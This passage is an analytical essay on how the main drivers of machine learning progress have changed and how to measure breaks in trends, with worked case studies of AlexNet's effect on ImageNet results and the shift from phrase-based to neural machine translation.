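# Past changes in what drove machine learning progress, and what they tell forecasters

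## Drivers, transitions and how to measure a break in a trend

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, programs improve by adjusting to data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The main source of progress has changed several times over the decades. Image recognition went from visual features that engineers designed by hand to deep neural networks, which learn their own features from examples. Translation went from phrase statistics to neural networks, and the strongest game-playing programs came to combine search with learning. In language modelling, the task of predicting the next word of a text, transformers (networks that relate all the words of a passage to each other at once) replaced recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. Developers then began to train such models on huge amounts of unlabelled text before giving them any specific task. Since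 2024, much of the gain has come from reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to work through a problem at length before answering.

Forecasters often predict AI progress by extending the trend in past results. Each change in the source of progress puts that practice in doubt, because the old trend may no longer hold if the present source runs out and another replaces it.

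A source of progress can run out for practical reasons, such as a shortage of chips. Reasoning models improved partly because they were allowed to think longer. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, this could go so fast only because thinking time started near zero. Going from no thinking to one minute per question was feasible, but ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary questions would take more computer chips than the world has, so the gain may be a one-off.

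In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander predicts that if the current method stops responding to more resources, the leading companies will try alternatives they already have. After a few months of confusion, he expects progress to resume from the same level at the same rate. He bases this partly on history, since in his account new methods have usually let progress continue where an older one gave out. That claim can be checked against the record of earlier changes.

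### Terms

A *driver* is the method or input that produces most of a field's gains during a period. A *driver transition* occurs when one driver replaces another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describing one. Every so often, he says, "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit". From 2020 to 2023 developers mainly scaled up training on internet text, and in 2024 reinforcement learning became a new focus. Amodei adds that sometimes a new type of scaling joins the old one without replacing it, which makes some transitions hard to date.

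The *aggregate trend* is how the best result on a measure changes over time, whatever method produced it. On a graph with one curve for each method, it follows the highest curve at each point in time.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, and the *reference class* is that set, chosen because its cases seem similar enough to the new one to predict it. Suppose a commuter's train was late on 30 of the last 150 working days. The base rate is 20%, which is a sensible forecast for tomorrow if the commuter knows nothing else. If snow is expected, and the train was late on eight of the last ten snowy days, the base rate for snowy days is 80%. That is probably the better guide, though it rests on only ten days. Forecasters have a worse version of this problem when they use past driver transitions as a reference class, because there are few transitions and no two are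 much alike.

A forecaster who distrusts every reference class can use *Lindy's rule*, which assumes that a process of unknown cause will, at the median, last as long again as it has lasted so far. Applying the rule, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* dates the current era of scaling from 2019 and gets roughly seven more years.

### Four ways a transition can go

Suppose the best score on a test has risen by two points a year and is 50 in year 3, when the old driver stops producing gains. The table shows how the score changes after that in four different scenarios. All the numbers are invented.

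| Year | Trend continues | Trend steps up | Slope changes | Trend stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 52 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| 5 | 54 | 62 | 60 | 50 |
| 6 | 56 | 64 | 65 | 50 |
| 7 | 58 | 66 | 70 | 52 |

If a trend continues through a change of method, its graph is a single straight line that shows no sign of the change. In a step, the line jumps eight points and then runs parallel to its old course. A forecaster who extended the old line would have the right slope but would stay four years behind. In a change of slope, the line bends up or down, and the forecaster's error grows. With an upward bend, the error by year 7 is 12 points, or six years of progress at the old rate. In a stall, the line goes flat, then climbs again at its old slope, three years behind the original trend.

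When a new method replaces an old one, the shape of the overall trend depends on when the new method overtakes and how fast it improves. Progress with any one method tends to slow as the method matures. If the new method overtakes just as the old one slows, the overall trend can stay almost straight. If the new method improves faster than the old one ever did, the trend steepens when the new one overtakes. If the old method levels off before a successor is ready, the trend plateaus.

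A step appears in a trend when a new method enters the record already well above the old one. If two smooth curves simply cross, there is no gap between them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives a clear case, the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ships held the record until 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting gradually faster since 1903, but their speeds did not enter the record because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles in one hop. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the flight, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners.

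The other outcomes also have historical examples. AI Impacts' long-running *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no large jump in the total bandwidth of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018, even though engineers switched from copper to optical fibre around 1980. By contrast, the record temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and the rate rose to 5.7 kelvin a year with a new family of ceramic materials in the late 1980s. As an example of a stall, Grace notes that nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

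Jumps in a trend often coincide with changes in its rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and a forecaster who moves the old trend line up without changing its slope will probably still guess too low.

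### What goes on the vertical axis

The usual measure in machine learning is a *benchmark*, a fixed test for scoring and comparing systems. The ImageNet contest, for instance, began in 2010 and each year scored image-labeling programs by the share of labels they got wrong. A benchmark's units are somewhat arbitrary, since whoever writes the test decides how many easy and hard items to include.

*BLEU* is an automatic score from 0 to 100 for machine translations, based on how much their words and short word sequences overlap with those in human reference translations. A good translation that uses different words can therefore score badly.

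An *Elo rating* measures playing strength in chess, Go and similar games, and only differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points, and a player rated 200 above about 76%, wherever the two are on the scale. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players who earned them against each other.

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a system. Because it is an input rather than a result, it often replaces time on the horizontal axis. Developers can also buy more of it, so it is a possible driver of progress.

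### Jump size in years

Points of BLEU and points of Elo have no common unit, so a comparison across fields needs a conversion. The researchers at AI Impacts convert everything into years. In the form that suits the cases here:

**jump size in years = (new record − old record) ÷ (yearly gain on the old trend) − years since the old record**

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example with invented round numbers. The old record is 600 units, and progress has run at two units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years, which is how early the new record arrived.

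Because of the subtraction at the end, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once has a jump size of zero. It has only caught up with its old trend line. In the table above, the jump size is (60 − 50) ÷ 2 − 1 = 4 years for the step, 1.5 years for the first point after the change of slope, and −3 years for the first new record after the stall.

Epidemiologists have a more formal version of the same idea, which they use to judge whether a new law or treatment changed a trend in illness or deaths. The model in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* is

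Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D + ε

Here Y is the outcome at time t, T is the time of the interruption, and D is 0 before T and 1 after. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the slope before the interruption, β₂ is the sudden change in level, β₃ is the change in slope, and ε is noise. The analyst extends the earlier trend line past T to estimate what would have happened without the interruption, and measures both changes against that line.

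Each of the four outcomes corresponds to different values of β₂ and β₃. If the trend continues, both are zero. In a step, β₂ is positive and β₃ is zero, while in a corner β₂ is zero and β₃ is positive. In a stall, β₃ equals −β₁, so the new slope is zero. The jump size in years is β₂ ÷ β₁, the change in level divided by the old yearly gain, as long as the old record lies on the trend line. This formula omits β₃, so the slopes before and after each transition have to be compared separately.

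Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) warn in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* that analysts often skip the essential step of stating what kind of change they expect before they look at the data. In a noisy series, analysts can nearly always find some break that fits. Another safeguard is to test a curve on data not used to fit it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI researchers fit several curves to the history of each measure, including a straight line and an accelerating curve, and compare how well each predicts results they held back.

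### Why the answer moves with the scale and the history

In another invented example, the best system gets 20% of the items on a test wrong. Two years later the best system gets 16% wrong, and a year after that a new method gets 4% wrong. How big is the jump?

Under the old trend, raw error fell by two points a year. The new method cut it by 12 points, which is six years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the one year that passed leaves a jump of five years.

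Raw percentages are a poor scale near their limit. In *More on progress in image recognition*, srconstantin (2017) reversed an earlier conclusion, based on accuracy percentages, that image recognition was slowing down. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so its curve has to flatten however good the systems get. The logarithm of the error avoids this problem because every halving of the error counts the same. Going from 20% to 16% error is about a third of a halving and took two years. Going from 16% to 4% is two full halvings, which would take a little over 12 years at that pace, so the jump is about 11 years.

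The reciprocal of the error, 1 ÷ error, is the average number of items per mistake. It rose from 5 to 6.25 in two years, then to 25 in the next year. On this scale, the jump was 29 years ahead of the earlier linear trend.

| Scale | Yearly gain on the old trend | Gain by the new method | Jump size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2 points | 12 points | 5 years |
| Logarithm of error | 0.16 halvings | 2 halvings | about 11 years |
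| Reciprocal of error | 0.625 items per mistake | 18.75 items per mistake | 29 years |

The data alone don't determine which scale is right. The best choice is the one on which the old trend would have been a straight line, and identifying it takes either a long history or some understanding of the field. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* prefers the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error rate, because going from 50% wrong to 49% is surely easier than going from 2% to 1%.

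The assumed shape of the old curve can matter even more. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace finds that it was around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. However, the sizes of British warships, used as a proxy for ships in general, fit a steeper-than-exponential curve rather well, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years early.

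All of this is worse when there are few earlier results. In the invented test above, only two determine the old trend. If the first had shown an error rate of 18% instead of 20%, the old rate would have been one percentage point a year, and the jump on raw error would have been 11 years instead of 5. The researchers at AI Impacts do not calculate a jump for a data point with fewer than two earlier ones. They generally assume a straight or exponential trend, and take the average rate between the first and last data points of the stretch they judge relevant. When progress seems to have moved to a faster rate, they usually wait for a third data point before starting a new trend. These rules are sensible but require a lot of judgement. AI Impacts' data on land speed records contain no jump of ten years or more when one line runs through all of them, but four (of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years) when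 the researchers split the record into several lines.

### The ten-year threshold

AI Impacts calls a jump in a technological trend a *discontinuity* if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Jumps of 10 to 100 years are moderate, and larger ones are large. A discontinuity is *robust* if the old trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departs from it. This convention comes from a survey of about 37 technological trends over long periods, and it works reasonably well for keeping noise out of a list of pyramids, bridges and explosives.

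A threshold of ten years' progress fits fast fields less well, because it requires a much larger advance in them. An advance must beat the previous trend by about 10% where a measure improves by 1% a year, but by a factor of about a thousand where it doubles every year. A new method in machine learning could put a field three or four years ahead in one step, and become its main driver of progress, without coming near the threshold.

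A count of discontinuities can also miss a corner, where the pace changes without a large jump. In the table of four histories, the pace rises from two points a year to five, but no point is more than 1.5 years early when measured from the previous record. The same thing happened with the land speed records. The rate went from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164 around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, yet the count on the single-line reading is still zero. The count also leaves out stalls.

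Measuring a break in years of progress at the old rate also works poorly when the measure is new. The first scooter of a given brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside to deal with separately. That is reasonable for scooters but more awkward for an AI system that does something no earlier system could do, because there is no old trend to compare it with.

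The size of a jump does not show whether it mattered. The steamship *Great Eastern* was far larger than any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years.

How common discontinuities look depends on all these choices. In that same discussion, the AI Impacts researchers called the base rate of large jumps extremely low, having verified about five jumps of more than ten years at the time. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 of 50 technologies as having had a big one, by judgement rather than by a formula. It includes the transistor for its advantage over the vacuum tube, but grants that one could, with some effort, see continuity there too. Machine learning's best-known candidate is AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, when there were only two earlier years of results from which to estimate a trend.

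## Image recognition before and after 2012

AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the 2012 ImageNet contest, and the best program from any other team mislabelled 26.2%. The other leading teams all entered variations on one design that computer vision researchers had been refining for most of a decade, and AlexNet did not use that design at all.

### The older pipeline

The older programs worked in stages, and only the last stage learned from labelled examples. They first cut a photograph into many small, overlapping patches and described each with a short list of numbers. The usual description was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which the computer scientist David Lowe designed by hand. It records the direction and strength of brightness changes within a patch, so it stays much the same when the light or the camera position changes a little.

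The program then had to turn all these descriptions into one list of fixed length, because a classifier needs the same number of inputs for every image. In the simplest method, the bag of visual words, engineers sort patches from many images into clusters, and the program counts how many patches of a new image fall into each cluster. Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, describe an encoding that keeps more information. It treats the patches of all images as draws from a mixture of K bell curves, and records how the patches of one image deviate from that mixture. For the centre of curve k, the deviation is

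**Gₖ = 1 ÷ (T√wₖ) × Σₜ γₜ(k) (xₜ − μₖ) ÷ σₖ**

Here T is the number of patches in the image, xₜ is the description of patch t, and γₜ(k) is the probability that the patch came from curve k. The curve has weight wₖ, mean μₖ and spread σₖ. An image with typical patches gets values near zero. Similar terms cover the spread and the number of patches for each curve, so with K curves and D numbers per patch, the whole image has (2D + 1)K numbers.

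Finally, a linear classifier for each category multiplied each of these numbers by a weight and added up the results, and the program guessed the categories with the highest totals. Training adjusted only these weights, not SIFT, which engineers had fixed beforehand, or the bell curves, which they had fitted without using the labels. If SIFT threw away a detail that separates two breeds of dog, the classifier could not recover it.

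This design seems to have had few gains left by 2012. In the official ImageNet (2012) results, eight entries from three teams used it, and all had error rates between 26.2% and 27.3%. The best entry added up the scores of classifiers built on four kinds of feature. The University of Oxford's team used 135,000 numbers per image for each of two kinds of patch description, but its error rate was slightly higher.

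### What AlexNet changed

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) describes AlexNet, a network trained on only raw pixel values and the correct labels. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. Each filter is a grid of weights that responds to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, wherever it occurs. Filters in each later layer respond to patterns in the previous layer's output. AlexNet had five convolutional layers, then three in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer below, with 60 million weights in all.

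Training went through 1.2 million labelled images about 90 times. After every batch of 128 images, the algorithm adjusted the weights in every layer to reduce the error. Researchers call this end-to-end learning, because an error in the final answer changes even the filters applied directly to the pixels. Training took five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were built for video games and do many simple calculations at once.

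Several of the refinements made only a small difference by themselves, compared with the gap of about nine points between the network and the older pipeline. Using a wider network spread over two GPUs cut the error by 1.2 percentage points, normalising the outputs of neighbouring filters cut it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring outputs cut it by 0.3. Two precautions against memorising the training images mattered more, since the network overfitted badly without them. One was to train on shifted and mirrored copies of each image, and the other was to switch off a random half of the units in two layers at each step.

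Krizhevsky and his colleagues also made a forecast, writing that all their experiments suggested their results would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

### Earlier networks that won smaller contests

Little in this recipe was new. Between 1988 and 1998, Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories built convolutional networks that read handwritten digits on cheques. By 2006, others had trained such networks on GPUs about four times as fast as on ordinary processors.

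The closest predecessors came from a Swiss laboratory, IDSIA. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) reported the best published results on three small benchmarks, using convolutional networks trained on GPUs. The group's networks won four image-recognition contests between May 2011 and September 2012. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) described a system that averaged the predictions of 25 networks and misread 0.54% of a set of German traffic signs, half the human error rate and a third of the next best program's. On handwritten Chinese characters, the group's network got 6.5% wrong, against 10% for the previous best method. The paper estimated that training this network without GPUs would have taken more than a year.

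All of these tests used small images. ImageNet had full-size photographs in 1,000 categories, and until 2012 sceptics could still doubt that the method would work on them. Krizhevsky and his colleagues recall that most vision researchers at the time thought vision systems had to be designed by hand.

### The ImageNet record

The contest's main measure was *top-5 error*, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) gives the winning scores up to 2014, and the organisers' closing slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), give the scores from then until the contest ended.

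| Year | Winning top-5 error | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features, linear classifier |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Fisher vectors, linear classifier |
| 2012 | 16.4% | AlexNet (average of five networks) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Convolutional networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | GoogLeNet, 22 layers |
| 2015 | 3.6% | ResNet, up to 152 layers |
| 2016 | 3.0% | Mixture of existing deep networks |
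| 2017 | 2.3% | Networks that reweight their own features |

### How big the jump was

The error rate fell by 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points a year on the old trend and by 25.8 − 16.4 = 9.4 points with AlexNet, a jump of 9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years. On a logarithmic scale, the old trend was 0.128 halvings of the error rate a year and AlexNet's improvement was 0.654, a jump of 4.1 years. The number of images per mistake, which is the reciprocal of the error rate, rose from 3.55 to 3.88 and then to 6.10 with AlexNet, a jump of 5.7 years. Rounded, these match the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts reports, all well short of its ten-year threshold.

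The inputs are sound, within limits. AlexNet's best entry had an error rate of 15.3%, but it also trained on images from outside the contest, so 16.4% is the fairer figure. A bigger concern is that the organisers changed some of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and again in 2012, so the three scores come from somewhat different tests.

The 2012 test was probably harder than the 2011 one. Xerox's research centre won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012 it entered jointly with the French institute INRIA and scored 27.1%, even though its new training method was about 2% better than its previous one on the validation images. A single AlexNet network also did worse on the 2012 test, with 18.2% error against 17.0% on the 2010 test. Krizhevsky and his colleagues report results for both AlexNet and older methods on the 2010 images, where the best older methods had reached 28.2% and then 25.7%.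 This is the cleanest comparison available, and it makes the jump slightly smaller.

| Inputs | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners (28.2, 25.8, 16.4) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| AlexNet with extra training images (15.3) | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Same 2010 test images throughout (28.2, 25.7, 17.0) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Old rate from the older methods in all three contests (28.2 to 26.2) | 8.4 | 11.3 | 15.4 |

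The last row shows how much the result depends on the estimated old rate. The older methods did no better in 2012 than in 2011. Counting that year as part of the old trend cuts the estimated rate by at least half, and the jump then equals more than ten years of progress on two scales. I would not put much weight on that row, since the harder 2012 test explains some of the apparent stall.

Two earlier results, even if exact, could not establish the shape of the trend. A straight line, a steady percentage decline and a straight line in images per mistake all pass exactly through 28.2% and 25.8%. Their predictions for 2012 are 23.4%, 23.6% and 23.8%, too close for one more year of data to distinguish them. Yet they reach AlexNet's 16.4% in the contests of 2015, 2016 and 2018 respectively. A third or fourth year of results from the older methods might have narrowed this down, but AlexNet arrived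 before those data were available.

### The slope after the step

The winning error rate fell by 8.5% of its value between 2010 and 2011. In the five years after AlexNet's win, it fell by 29%, 43%, 46%, 17% and 23%, so even the smallest of these drops was twice the earlier one. The speedup is less clear in percentage points. The later drops were 4.7, 5.0, 3.1, 0.6 and 0.7 points, and only the first three exceeded the 2.4-point drop between 2010 and 2011.

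Extending the 2010–11 trend to 2017 shows how far ahead of it each winner was, in years:

| Year | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 2013 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 12 |
| 2014 | 5.0 | 12 | 30 |
| 2015 | 5.3 | 18 | 68 |
| 2016 | 4.5 | 19 | 84 |
| 2017 | 3.8 | 21 | 114 |

Measured by raw error, the lead over the pre-2012 trend hardly grows, as we would expect from a one-time jump. But that trend would have reached zero error in about 2022, so it is a poor baseline for the later years. On the other two scales, most of the lead built up after 2012. Some of the faster progress came from more people working on the problem, since the number of entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016.

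Jumps of this size also happened without a change of driver. The contest had a localisation task, in which a program had to name the object and draw a box around it. According to Park and colleagues, the winning error on this task fell from 43% in 2011 to 25% in 2014, and then to 9% in 2015. On a logarithmic scale, the last drop was 4.7 years ahead of trend, slightly more than AlexNet's jump in classification. Convolutional networks had already been winning the task for three years.

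### Benchmarks that cross 2012

Trends on older benchmarks broke at different times. Neural networks were among the leaders on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from the 1990s. The record error was about 0.7% in 1998, 0.40% in 2003, 0.35% in 2010 and 0.23% in February 2012. It fell by about 2% a year from 2003 to 2010 and by 19% a year over the next two years, when researchers turned to GPUs. The evidence for this change in trend is weak, because the improvement after 2010 was only 12 of the 10,000 test images. The error rate then leveled off near the human rate of roughly 0.2%.

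In February 2012, months before AlexNet's win, Cireşan and colleagues cut the record error on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, from 18.5% to 11.2%. That was a 39% reduction, compared with AlexNet's 36%, so anyone following CIFAR-10 had already seen a break of similar proportions.

Scores on PASCAL VOC, an annual contest that ended in 2012, jumped later than scores on ImageNet, after a stall. The contest's best-known task was finding every object of 20 kinds in a photograph. In 2013, Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley wrote that scores on this task had levelled off over the previous few years. They adapted a network trained on ImageNet to the task and raised the best score by more than 30%.

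The same change in what drove progress therefore reached MNIST around 2010, CIFAR-10 by early 2012, ImageNet that autumn and PASCAL VOC detection a year later. An average over all four benchmarks would rise more smoothly than ImageNet alone, so a forecaster who looks only at ImageNet will probably overestimate how sudden the change was.

### How far to trust the end of the curve

By 2015 the winning error was below the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had measured for one trained human annotator. With errors that low, it is unclear whether later gains reflected better vision or a better fit to one set of images.

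In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested the programs on new images collected with the original procedure. Accuracy on the first guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet images, so the published scores had overstated how well the programs would do on new photographs. But the ranking of the programs barely changed, and gains on the old images came with somewhat larger gains on the new ones. This is good evidence that the progress was real.

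Incorrect labels are a separate problem. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabelled those images in 2020 and found that recent gains looked smaller on the new labels. Many of the wrong labels don't add to top-5 error, because a program gets five guesses, but some still cause errors that a program could avoid only by luck.

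Error that no model can avoid makes progress at the end of the curve look slower than it was. The error halved 0.73 times a year between 2012 and 2015, but only 0.32 times a year between 2015 and 2017. If, for illustration, 1.5 percentage points of the error came from bad labels, subtracting them would change the two rates to 0.94 and 0.70, and most of the slowdown would disappear.

The contest ended in 2017, but researchers kept using its images, usually scoring only a system's first guess. The best accuracy on that stricter measure rose from about 63% for AlexNet to over 90% in 2021. Because so many of the labels are doubtful, the remaining differences between leading systems are weak evidence of which one recognizes images better.

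### A step and a steeper slope

Progress in image recognition jumped in 2012 and was faster afterward. The jump was worth about three to six years of progress at the old pace, most plausibly around four. The faster pace mattered more. The 2017 winner had an error of 2.3%, which the field would have reached in about 2038 if the logarithm of the error had kept falling at its old rate. The faster pace accounts for about 17 of those 21 years. A forecaster in late 2012 who had shifted the old trend line to AlexNet's level and kept its slope would have expected an error of about 10.5% in 2017.

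## Machine translation from phrase-based to neural systems

Neural machine translation at first scored below the older methods, unlike AlexNet, which far outscored older programs when it entered the ImageNet record. *Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2016), a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, compares systems on one fixed English-German test. In 2015 a neural system from the University of Montreal scored 18.9 BLEU, while Edinburgh's best older system scored 22.0. A year later Edinburgh's own neural system scored 24.7.

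### How a phrase-based system translates

Until about 2016 most leading systems were statistical, and the most common kind was phrase-based. The English clause "because the dog chased the man" becomes "weil der Hund den Mann jagte" in German, with the verb at the end.

A phrase-based system starts from a phrase table, a list of short word sequences with their possible translations. Software builds the table from millions of sentences paired with human translations, by matching up the words in each pair and counting which sequences correspond. For "the man", an English-German table would list both "der Mann", the subject form, and "den Mann", the object form, each with a probability.

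A language model then estimates how likely a string of German words is, from counts of short sequences in ordinary German text. This text needs no translation, so there is far more of it. A reordering model charges a penalty whenever the system takes the English phrases out of their original order. The system adds up these scores, each with its own weight, and searches for the translation t of the source s with the highest total:

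**score(s, t) = Σₘ λₘ hₘ(s, t)**

Each hₘ is a score and λₘ is its weight. Here are two candidates, with invented log-probabilities and weights of 1 for the phrase table, 0.5 for the language model and 0.3 for reordering.

| Candidate | Phrase table | Language model | Reordering | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weil der Hund jagte den Mann | −4 | −14 | 0 | −11.0 |
| weil der Hund den Mann jagte | −4 | −10 | −4 | −10.2 |

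Both translations use the same phrases, so the phrase table scores them equally. The correct order has a reordering penalty of 4 (one word skipped forwards, then three back), but the language model gives it a much higher probability, so its total score is higher. If the reordering weight were 0.6, the wrong order would score higher. Developers therefore tuned the weights on held-out sentences, usually to get the highest BLEU.

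In a later set of slides, *Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich (2018) describes the main research trend of this period as feature engineering. Researchers improved a system by thinking of another feature function hₘ to add, much as vision researchers did before 2012.

### How a neural system translates

An encoder-decoder network replaces all of these parts with one network. Training adjusts all its weights together, so that the human translation of each training sentence becomes more probable. The network writes one word at a time, and the probability of a translation T is the product of the probabilities of its words:

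**p(T | S) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, S)**

The encoder, a recurrent network, reads "because the dog chased the man" once in each direction. It turns each word j into a list of numbers hⱼ that also reflects the words around it. In the first versions, the decoder, which writes the German, received only the encoder's final state. This list had the same length for every sentence, and translation quality fell on long sentences.

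Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues removed this bottleneck with attention. Suppose the decoder has written "weil der Hund", and its internal state is now s₃. A small network compares s₃ with each hⱼ and produces a score e₄ⱼ. The scores become weights that add up to 1, and the weights give an average of the encoder's lists:

**α₄ⱼ = exp(e₄ⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(e₄ₖ)**

**c₄ = Σⱼ α₄ⱼ hⱼ**

In this example the weights might be 0.45 on "man", 0.30 on the "the" before it, 0.15 on "chased" and 0.10 on everything else. The average c₄ then mostly carries information about "the man". From c₄, s₃ and the last word written, the decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. "Den" should get a higher probability than "der", because the state already reflects a subject, "der Hund". Two steps later most of the weight falls on "chased", and the decoder writes "jagte". The network does this without being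 given a rule about German verbs or a table of phrases. In practice the system keeps and extends about ten of the best partial translations at each step.

The idea was old. Sennrich's timeline begins with an encoder-decoder from 1987 that had a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words.

### The pace before neural systems

Measuring a jump in translation quality requires knowing the earlier pace of improvement, which is hard to establish. Since 2006, teams have entered systems each year in WMT, a workshop and later a conference on machine translation, where they all translate the same new texts. From 2007, human judges ranked five translations of a sentence from best to worst. These rankings show which system won that year, but not whether it was better than the previous year's winner.

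In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) asked crowd workers to rate single translations on a 100-point scale instead. Workers separately rated fluency and adequacy, or how well a translation expressed the meaning of a human one. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations and discarded the ratings of workers who did not reliably score these lower, which removed over 40% of the workers. They used the remaining ratings to compare the best WMT systems of 2007 and 2012 in seven language pairs.

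The 2012 texts were probably harder. To correct for this, the researchers translated both test sets with one current system and added the difference between its scores to the gain.

| Measure | Best 2012 system minus best 2007 system | Correction for difficulty | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4.5 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| Adequacy | 2.0 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| BLEU | 2.1 | 11.4 | 13.5 |

The estimate is about two points a year on either human scale, but the correction accounts for more than half of it. The 2007 texts had been public for years by then, and if the current system had trained on any of them, it would have scored too high on the old test and made the correction too large. Its Czech-to-English BLEU fell from 52.3 on the 2007 texts to 25.0 on the 2012 texts, more than twice the fall for any other language into English. Graham and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that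 harder texts lower scores more in language pairs that are already difficult. Either way, two points a year is better read as an upper estimate.

English to German is the language pair with the longest useful history, and its nine-point gain in BLEU came with almost no improvement that human raters noticed. On the 2007 test set, the best system of 2007 scored 14.6 BLEU and the current system scored 23.6. On the same texts, raters' scores for fluency fell slightly, from 53.7 to 52.3, and their scores for adequacy rose from 58.3 to 60.3. After correction for difficulty, BLEU rose by 7.5 points from 2007 to 2012, or 1.5 a year, while fluency did not improve and adequacy rose by 2.9 points.

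### The Edinburgh series and the size of the jump

Every system in Sennrich's series translated the same 2013 news texts from English to German, so the test's difficulty did not change. The syntax-based systems were also statistical, but they used rules about grammatical structure instead of plain word sequences.

| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | |
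| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 (Montreal) |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| 2017 | | | 26.0 |

The best score rose from 20.3 in 2013 to 22.0 in 2015, or 0.85 points a year. The neural system of 2016 beat the 2015 record by 2.7 points, a gain that would have taken about 3.2 years at that rate. It came one year after that record, so it was about 2.2 years ahead of the trend.

Other choices of the old trend give very different answers:

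| Old trend | Points a year | Jump in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| English-German estimate for 2007 to 2012, from Graham and colleagues | 1.5 | 0.8 years |
| Syntax-based systems, 2013 to 2015 | 1.3 | 1.1 years |
| Best Edinburgh system, 2013 to 2015 | 0.85 | 2.2 years |
| Phrase-based systems, 2013 to 2016 | 0.4 | 8 years |
| Phrase-based systems, 2013 to 2015 | 0.25 | about 15 years |

The last two rows measure neural translation's lead over phrase-based systems, which had nearly stopped improving. They are little evidence about the aggregate trend, because syntax-based systems had already taken the lead in 2015. A forecaster who followed only phrase-based systems would have seen a break large enough for AI Impacts' ten-year list, but the best score rose only modestly. The first row comes from a different test, so it is only a rough check.

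After the step, scores rose somewhat faster, gaining 1.3 points between 2016 and 2017. That put the neural system 2.7 years ahead of the old trend, up from 2.2. This is only one year's gain, so it is weak evidence that the trend became steeper.

Neural systems' scores rose 5.8 points between 2015 and 2016. Extrapolating from the best overall score would have missed this rise, because neural systems were still three points below the record in 2015. Two changes at Edinburgh explain much of the rise. One dealt with rare words, which early networks failed on because their vocabulary was fixed. Sennrich's group split these words into pieces, which raised a network's English-German score on another test from 22.0 to 22.8, still short of the statistical system's 24.4.

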